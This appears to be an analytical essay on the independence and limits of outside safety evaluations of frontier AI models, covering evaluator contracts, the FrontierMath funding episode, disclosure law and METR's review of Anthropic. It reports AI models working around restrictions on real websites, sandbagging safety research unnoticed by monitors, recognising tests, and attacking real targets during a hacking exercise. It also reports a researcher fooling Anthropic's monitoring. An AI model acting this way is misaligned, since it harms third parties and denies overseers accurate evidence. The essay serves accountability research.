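OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators, which is more than most developers have done. Under these terms, an evaluator may publish non-commercial research based on its work only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the output of unreleased models, and the terms of the contract.

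OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and such a review can catch real mistakes. Several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after it. But the excerpts let OpenAI refuse approval for any reason, and when no report appears, readers can't tell whether OpenAI blocked one or the evaluator never wrote one.

This is more serious because an unreleased model is defined as any version or snapshot that isn't public when the evaluator wants to publish. Evaluators often test an early snapshot that the company never releases, so their results can stay confidential even after the finished model goes on sale. Under one excerpt, most of these duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will usually be obsolete.

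An evaluator bound by these terms would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much it earned or who could edit its findings. Such terms may partly explain why the reports that Staufer and colleagues graded averaged only 0.15 out of 2 on how evaluators were chosen and paid.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers used outside evaluators, relying partly on the companies' answers to a survey. The table covers the five developers for which the institute found outside testing.

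| Developer and model | Evaluators named | Longest continuous access | When evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | After the company's review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and government bodies | Two to three weeks | Without approval for independent tests of the released model, otherwise after review |
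| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None by name | Three to five weeks | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None by name | More than five weeks | After the company's review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body | Not given | Without approval, after release |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the comparison mentions no outside testing of the models it covers. That isn't proof that none took place.

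Some of these freedoms are more limited than they appear. OpenAI lets evaluators publish without approval if they test the released model independently, but any customer could do much the same. Google's evaluators chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated the severity of their findings and wrote the internal reports, so the company made the final judgement. OpenAI's outside tests ended after its staff were already using the model widely, so the tests couldn't have delayed that use.

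The evaluators' names also matter, because readers can use them to check for conflicts of interest. One of the nine evaluators of GPT-5 was Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Its engineers may have done excellent work, but a reader who sees only "nine outside organisations" would assume all nine were independent. For Google and xAI, readers can't make even this check.

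METR's terms with developers have improved. It tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements, with no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stresses that those tests should not be considered audits. In the 2026 pilot, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response to their comments.

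The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and they could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before they approved the use of that information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that, at the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, so outsiders might never learn of a withdrawal.

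When a company withdraws from an evaluation without public notice, its exit can distort the record in the same way as publication bias. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies and finds serious problems at four. If two of those four withdraw, readers see eight reports, two of which describe serious problems. The apparent rate is then 25% instead of the true 40%, although every published report is accurate. The evaluator could prevent this by publishing how many companies started the evaluation, without naming them.

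METR also disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons withholds information readers would want. Few evaluators have published anything as frank, and the disclosure lets readers treat METR's silence about differences between companies as uninformative.

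### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research non-profit, announced in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in any model's training data. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

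In January 2025 a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, revealed details that the acknowledgement had left out. Its author, whom Fortune describes as an Epoch contractor, wrote that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not emailing about the problems. The author believed most of them expected the problems to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the tests.

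Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. He added that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open, especially with the mathematicians, a remark also reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

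Epoch AI described the arrangement more fully a few days later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but a set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising, and would receive the statements of those 50 problems too. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

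The two accounts differ on what Epoch could have told its contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding. The later statement says Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 launch. But nothing had stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it had told some of them, though not systematically. The contract therefore doesn't explain why so many of the mathematicians didn't know about the funding.

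OpenAI's access mattered even if the company kept its promise not to train on the problems. As commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out, a developer can run a benchmark repeatedly on small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. This uses the problems to improve the model without training on them. Rival companies couldn't do this because they didn't have the problems.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer sharply criticized the set of 50. He argued that it wouldn't be a real test if OpenAI had the problem statements, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but wouldn't vouch for it until Epoch had checked it.

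Romer was right that the safeguard depended on OpenAI's restraint, but wrong to expect no independent test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released o3, which scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, notes that OpenAI had used a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had changed since then. The gap between 25% and 10% therefore isn't evidence of cheating. If anything, the 10% score suggests the released model hadn't memorised the solutions.

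The withheld solutions could have exposed a large unfair advantage but not a small one. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If it solves only 10% of the other 50, and the two sets are equally hard, the difference of 15 points is about three times its standard error:

standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.05

A result like that would be hard to explain by luck. But if the model solved 18% of the withheld set, the difference would be only 7 points with a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

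Epoch has since changed its practice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results page for the hardest problems, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donors and paid projects, including three for OpenAI, and commits Epoch to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. It also says that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. Epoch is the only owner of a newer collection of unsolved problems, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. It sells the programs that check answers to anyone who will pay, though as of July 2026 only OpenAI had bought them.

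In June 2026 Epoch also corrected or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems, about 42%. These errors probably affected scores more than any secret access did, and even a complete funding statement wouldn't have revealed them.

The December 2024 acknowledgement might have satisfied a journal that only required authors to name their supporters. Readers also needed to know who owned the problems, who could see the solutions, and whose permission Epoch needed to disclose any of this. A system card that cites an outside benchmark should give the same information about that benchmark.

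### What the law requires

The legal duties on outside evaluators, as of early December 2026, are much thinner than this.

| Rules | Status | Duty concerning outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign it | Have qualified independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force | Publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved |
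| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved |

Of the three, only the EU code makes outside testing the default. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory can skip it if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if the model is demonstrably about as safe as an existing one. Signatories must also give evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, and must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Signatories report mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see much less. The report they send the Office on each model should include any available reports from outside evaluators or a justification for using none.

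California's law places its fuller duties on "large frontier developers". They must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). For risks from a company's internal use of its models, the law instead provides for confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments brought it into line with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that a developer can comply by putting the information in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must justify the redactions and keep records of them.

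In both states, a company could apparently meet its duty to report on outside evaluators with one sentence, such as "Two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks." The phrase "extent to which" does not clearly cover who paid the evaluators, what they could publish or who edited their findings. New York may become stricter because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

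New York's bill originally would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, and California's policy working group had also recommended audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law includes them. For now, readers learn about an evaluator's independence mostly from what the evaluator and the developer choose to publish.

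### Results published against the developer's interest

Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. On 4 November OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the work as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

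A developer's unfavourable finding about its own model is usually stronger evidence than a favourable one, as with a drug manufacturer's trial of its own product. But an alarming result can also serve the developer's interests. It may advertise how powerful the model is, support rules that would burden smaller rivals, or build a reputation for honesty that makes the next reassuring report more persuasive. Publishing it may also let the company give its account before someone else does.

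A developer deserves less credit for publishing alarming news when the news is also good publicity, because a less candid company might have published it too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks it equally likely that a developer publishes bad news consistently or only when it suits the company. A consistent developer would publish a given finding 90% of the time. If the finding could only hurt the company, a selective developer might publish it 10% of the time, so seeing it published should raise the reader's confidence that the developer is consistent from 50% to 90%. If the finding had some publicity value, a selective developer might publish it 45% of the time, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 67%.

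By this standard, OpenAI's report deserves more credit than Anthropic's. The underperformance happened inside the company, where outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering it. Publishing it also casts doubt on OpenAI's safety research, because its models do some of that research. The disclosure could still benefit OpenAI in one way, since the underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some readers may find a model with scruples appealing.

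Anthropic's incidents involved other people's websites, so some might have become public without its report. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic did back its report with a burdensome step, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

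The unfavourable finding deserves credit, but Anthropic's claim that the incidents had minimal impact still needs the usual checks, because the company has an interest in that conclusion. One candid report also doesn't establish that the company published everything else. To check that, readers would need a list of the investigations it started, including any it didn't publish.

### A model disclosure statement

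A developer could cover most of these points in about ten lines near the front of a system card. The company and figures in this example are imaginary. A company with worse answers should fill in the same lines, stating, for example, that the head of sales chose the tests.

1. Example AI wrote this report and earns money from the model. All five members of the release committee own company shares, and no tester's pay depends on the release.
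2. The safety team chose the tests and thresholds on 2 March, before it had any results. It later dropped one test and added two, for the reasons in Appendix A.
3. The head of safety can delay a release without anyone else's agreement, and has done so for two of the last nine models.
4. The safety team wrote the text. Legal and communications staff changed its meaning in six places, and the safety team objected to one of these changes.
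5. The company removed four passages, three about methods of attack and one about training. An outside reviewer read all four and found that they don't affect the conclusions.
6. One of the seven internal reviewers considered the biological risk higher than this report does. Appendix B gives that reviewer's reasons.
7. Three outside evaluators began work and two finished. Each had 19 days with an early version of the model, with and without its safeguards.
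8. One evaluator received $150,000 and the other received free use of the model worth about $60,000. Neither payment depended on the findings.
9. Two of the evaluators' staff worked for Example AI in the past 36 months, and one still owns shares. Example AI has not invested in either organisation.
10. Example AI could correct factual errors and remove security details from the evaluators' reports, but could not block publication. It requested eight changes, and the evaluators accepted five.

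## Where the comparison fails: tests that outsiders cannot repeat

A company could complete every line of such a statement honestly and still be wrong about its model, so someone else has to check the work. An outsider can do this by reading the methods, re-analysing the data, rerunning the same test, or testing the claim in a new way.

| Kind of check | Reader of a medical review | Reader of a safety report |
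|---|---|---|
| Reading the methods | Can read the protocol, the search terms and the article on each published trial | Can read whatever the developer chose to describe |
| Re-analysing the data | Can recompute the pooled result from the trial articles, and can sometimes get patients' anonymised records | Usually has only final scores, without the model's answers or their grades |
| Rerunning the same test | Can repeat the search and selection. Another team can buy the drug and repeat a trial | Can rerun public benchmarks on the released model, but not secret tests or tests of unreleased versions |
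| Testing the claim in a new way | Can look for, or run, a trial with other patients or outcomes | Can devise new tests for the released model, attack its safeguards and study incidents |

The claim that a model's safeguards hold is the easiest for outsiders to test, because one working attack refutes it and anybody with an account can look for one. The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to test from outside, because the safeguards may be the only reason an outsider fails to draw out the ability.

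Even a single published figure can support a re-analysis. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), writing for METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. As an illustration, if output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code and to the square root of everything else, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which nobody can check without seeing the code. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and only Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked the mathematics.

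Medical reviewers can also combine trials by many teams, and if one team makes a mistake, the others may not share it. A safety report usually describes one team's tests of one model, and Ghosh and colleagues found that a model's score on a benchmark rarely comes from more than one party. Outside teams have little time to add their own results. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 only 12 weeks before its card for version 5.1, and any outside results for Fable 5 that came later would have described an old model.

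### What stands in the way

The most informative tests of dangerous abilities use a version of the model without safeguards. A developer can't release that version to everybody, because attackers could use the abilities that the safeguards block. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the same effect, since anyone could train the safeguards away. Only vetted outsiders can therefore repeat these tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions with and without safeguards. It also let several organisations read the model's reasoning, which can reveal whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

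Such access is usually voluntary. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic chose not to send Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before its release, the first time it had not sent AISI a new model.

Developers keep test questions secret because published questions leak into training data and some questions would help an attacker. An independent organisation can partly prevent the leaking by holding the questions, running them on any company's model, and publishing them only after it retires the test. Hazardous questions have to stay with vetted experts indefinitely.

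Developers also withdraw models or change them, sometimes without changing the name. They could almost entirely avoid this obstacle to repeating tests by giving each tested version a fixed label and keeping it available to evaluators for two years, even after customers have stopped using it.

Random variation affects every tester's results, including the developer's. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had a real internet connection and no cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the true rate is 21%, about one in ten teams that each do ten runs will see no such action, and about one in seven will see four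 or more. A team that sees none may think that a team that sees four has exaggerated, even though both did the same test properly. Testers can't remove this variation, but they can do enough runs to reduce its effect and report how many they did.

The cost of repeating a test grows with the number of runs. If a test has 1,000 tasks and the tester makes 20 attempts at each, using 100,000 output tokens per attempt, the output alone would cost $80,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can remove much of this cost by letting evaluators use the model for free. That helps less with tests that involve retraining a model, because few outsiders have the necessary equipment and skills. OpenAI gave this reason for asking outsiders to review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss instead of repeating them.

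Terms of use are the easiest obstacle to remove. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a study that found none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Companies' terms did not allow people to try to break a model's safeguards, even to assess a threat to national security, and researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Companies may have changed their terms since, but a developer that still has such terms is choosing to prevent checks that would cost it almost nothing.

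### When a rerun repeats the mistake

Even if outsiders could repeat every test, that would not be enough, because a rerun has the same design faults as the original. A drug trial that gives the rival drug at half the usual dose will favour the new drug every time somebody repeats it. If a virology test is too easy to show a difference between two models, it will not show one however many people run it.

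A more unusual fault in tests of a model's behaviour is that a model that notices it is being tested may act differently from the way it would in ordinary use. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026).

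A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour. The 43% that cheema quotes from Anthropic's own audit of the same model measures something narrower, so both figures could be right. In that audit, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of test awareness. Anthropic counted only scores of 6 or more, which required a link between the awareness and a specific choice by the model.

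An invented example shows why repetition can't solve the problem. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of about 1.4%:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

A hundred independent teams would agree on 1.4% and all be wrong about ordinary use. Comparing the suspicious runs with the others might reveal the gap, but only 40 of 1,000 runs would be free of suspicion, and about four of those would show misbehaviour. The unsuspicious runs may also differ in other ways, such as having simpler tasks.

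Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. After the hacking exercise, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated AISI's test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As in the original test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

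Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the test can't settle this, because the models would behave well in it under either explanation. The two explanations lead to different expectations about how the models will behave in ordinary use, and the developer holds most of the records of that use.

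Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. Patients who know they are in a trial may take their pills more reliably than other patients. Researchers can at least use a placebo to hide who is getting the drug and to measure how much of the improvement comes from being in a trial. Testers of AI models have no equally simple remedy. They can build tests from real past tasks, or suppress the internal signs that a model suspects a test and see whether its behaviour changes. The second method requires access to the model's weights.

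### The Tamiflu trials

Medical reviewers have also had to judge results that they couldn't check. In the best-known case, a 2006 Cochrane review concluded that oseltamivir, a flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu, reduced complications such as pneumonia. The reviewers had relied on a 2003 article that pooled ten trials. Roche had funded all ten, four of the article's six authors worked for the company, and only two of the trials had appeared in full in journals.

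In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed this out to Cochrane. The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked for the data on the other eight trials. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers refused to sign. They removed the eight trials from their review and withdrew the conclusion about complications. Meanwhile, governments had stockpiled the drug, and the UK spent about £424 million on its stockpile.

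Roche later released parts of its clinical study reports, the long documents companies prepare for drug regulators, and the European Medicines Agency supplied more. After a public campaign by the BMJ, Roche handed over the full reports in 2013, about four years after the first request. Cochrane's new review, published in 2014, covered 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug, and the reports ran to more than 160,000 pages.

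The reviewers found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. It did not reduce hospital admissions, and it caused more nausea and vomiting. They no longer accepted that it prevented pneumonia, partly because most of the trials had no strict definition of the illness, a weakness that no journal article had shown so clearly.

The data didn't end the argument. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published a re-analysis in *The Lancet* based on individual patients' records. They concentrated on patients with confirmed flu and found that 4.9% of those on Tamiflu later needed antibiotics for a chest complication, compared with 8.7% of those on a placebo. A foundation that had received money from Roche paid for the work, but funding alone did not explain the difference between the reviews. The two teams had made different choices about which patients and complications to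 count, and readers could at least see those choices and argue about them.

The Tamiflu case shows that outsiders can't always check results in medicine either. It also suggests that re-analysis can achieve a lot, because Jefferson's team changed its conclusions without repeating any trials. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to keep the model's full answers, the grades and the settings for each test, and give them to reviewers.

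A more serious difference is how quickly AI models go out of use. Tamiflu was the same drug in 2013 as in 2009, so the old trials still mattered when the reports arrived. If an AI developer resisted for four years, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time it handed over the records. Drug regulators also had their own copies of many of the Tamiflu documents, while no regulator has a comparable file on most AI models. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began to publish the reports that companies submit for new drugs, so reviewers now often have less need to persuade the company to release them.

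### Other ways to check a developer's work

Rival developers have the equipment and skill to test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its own alignment tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their results in August.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors.

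These results were unfavourable enough to both companies to suggest that they weren't just praising each other. Still, each has an interest in finding a rival's weaknesses, and both benefit if the industry looks responsible. Testers also know their own models better, so they may miss some of what the other company's models can do. The models tested were already public, so the exercise couldn't have delayed their release.

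Open test software makes tests easier to repeat. AISI maintains a free toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it published more of the software behind its evaluations. METR (2026) has released its own platform, Hawk. Two teams that use the same software can rule out many accidental differences between their results, but they will also share any bug in it. Open software also doesn't provide the missing model or the secret questions.

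Developers can also give a few outsiders access to confidential evidence and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 it began giving METR staff "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

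Such access can allow a new kind of test. Earlier in 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that could read those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. An outsider could not have found the weakness or learned why it mattered less than it seemed.

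Readers need a way to tell a thorough inspection from a brief one. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is an audit over a limited period with limited inside information, which is close to the best current practice. Level 4 is continuous verification strict enough to detect deception by the company. AVERI recommends level 1 as a general baseline for leading developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

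The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so a level 4 audit could still find that a company is dangerous. A favorable finding at level 1 could also be correct. This makes the scheme more like a grade for the certainty of medical evidence than an AMSTAR 2 rating, which assesses how well a review was done. Because a company could advertise a high level without mentioning the verdict, readers need to know both the level and what the audit found.

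### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports with access to evidence that the public can't see. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR obtained extra evidence in writing and in conversation, and Anthropic revised its report during the review.

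The next review was more critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

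Anthropic returned to the subject in its August risk report, telling the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim in similar terms. METR then spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November, it published a review of that section of the report and its own assessment.

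METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, headcount and records of AI use, and held about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

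The main results appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025.

| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About 2 times the earlier rate | A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| How fast have scores on a combined index of benchmarks risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis |
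| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times the earlier rate | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | A subjective guess with substantial uncertainty |

Most of the METR team accepted the overall figure of two. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one of Anthropic's researchers named hiring as probably the biggest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

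These results cover tasks that testers can define and grade clearly. AP (2026) summarised them more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and wider real-world ability uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In a randomised trial (METR, 2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

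METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also thought the public report understated the acceleration.

Brinsa describes how the two versions of the report differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out this doubt. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative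 than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence could be true even if METR's headline figure is right, because the two describe different quantities. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic should have told the public that it might be above or below the threshold. An appraiser using the adapted AMSTAR 2 items would mark this as failing item 13, which requires conclusions to reflect the weaknesses of the evidence.

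On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have contributed to the change, but the reason Anthropic gave does not address METR's view of the July models.

METR's readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these findings. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In METR's four-company pilot earlier in the year, by contrast, redactions important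 to the conclusions were exceptions, and the report noted them.

Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. The reason is plausible, since a description of how to double the pace of AI research would help rivals and, if faster progress is dangerous, could add to the danger, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead.

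METR disclosed that, before it had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between safety and capabilities research. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

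### How to score withheld evidence

AMSTAR 2 counts missing information as "no", so most of the redacted evidence would earn no credit. That seems harsh when publishing the evidence would help an attacker, but giving it full credit would be worse, because any developer could then pass by declaring its evidence too sensitive to share.

Judging the developer's conduct separately from the strength of the evidence solves this problem. A developer with a good reason for secrecy did nothing wrong by withholding a result, but the reader still doesn't know what the result was. An appraiser could note the reason and base the score on whether anyone independent has seen the evidence.

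| What the developer does | Has an outsider examined the evidence? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the evidence | Not required | As usual |
| Names what it withheld and gives a reason | Yes, and the outsider publishes whether it supports the conclusion | At most "partial yes" |
| Names what it withheld and gives a reason | No | "No", with a note if the reason is good |
| Doesn't mention the evidence | No | "No" |

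The "partial yes" should depend on whether the outsider was free to publish an unfavourable conclusion and on what the outsider examined. METR became more confident in its results for GPT-5 after OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model and the tests, but a company's answers are weaker evidence than records that an evaluator has inspected. AVERI's levels could help distinguish the two.

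Evidence withheld for commercial reasons should be published sooner than evidence withheld because it could help attackers. Instructions for evading DNA screening may be dangerous for decades, whereas a training method usually loses its commercial value as rivals discover it. A developer could therefore agree to publish commercially sensitive evidence after, for example, 18 months. That would be too late to affect the model's release, but readers could see whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound and take that into account when they weigh the next assessment.

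Under these rules, the evidence for faster research at Anthropic gets a "partial yes", because METR saw the evidence, described what kinds were missing, and published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's own. The division of computing power between safety and capabilities gets a "no", because Anthropic ended that check before METR could reach an answer.
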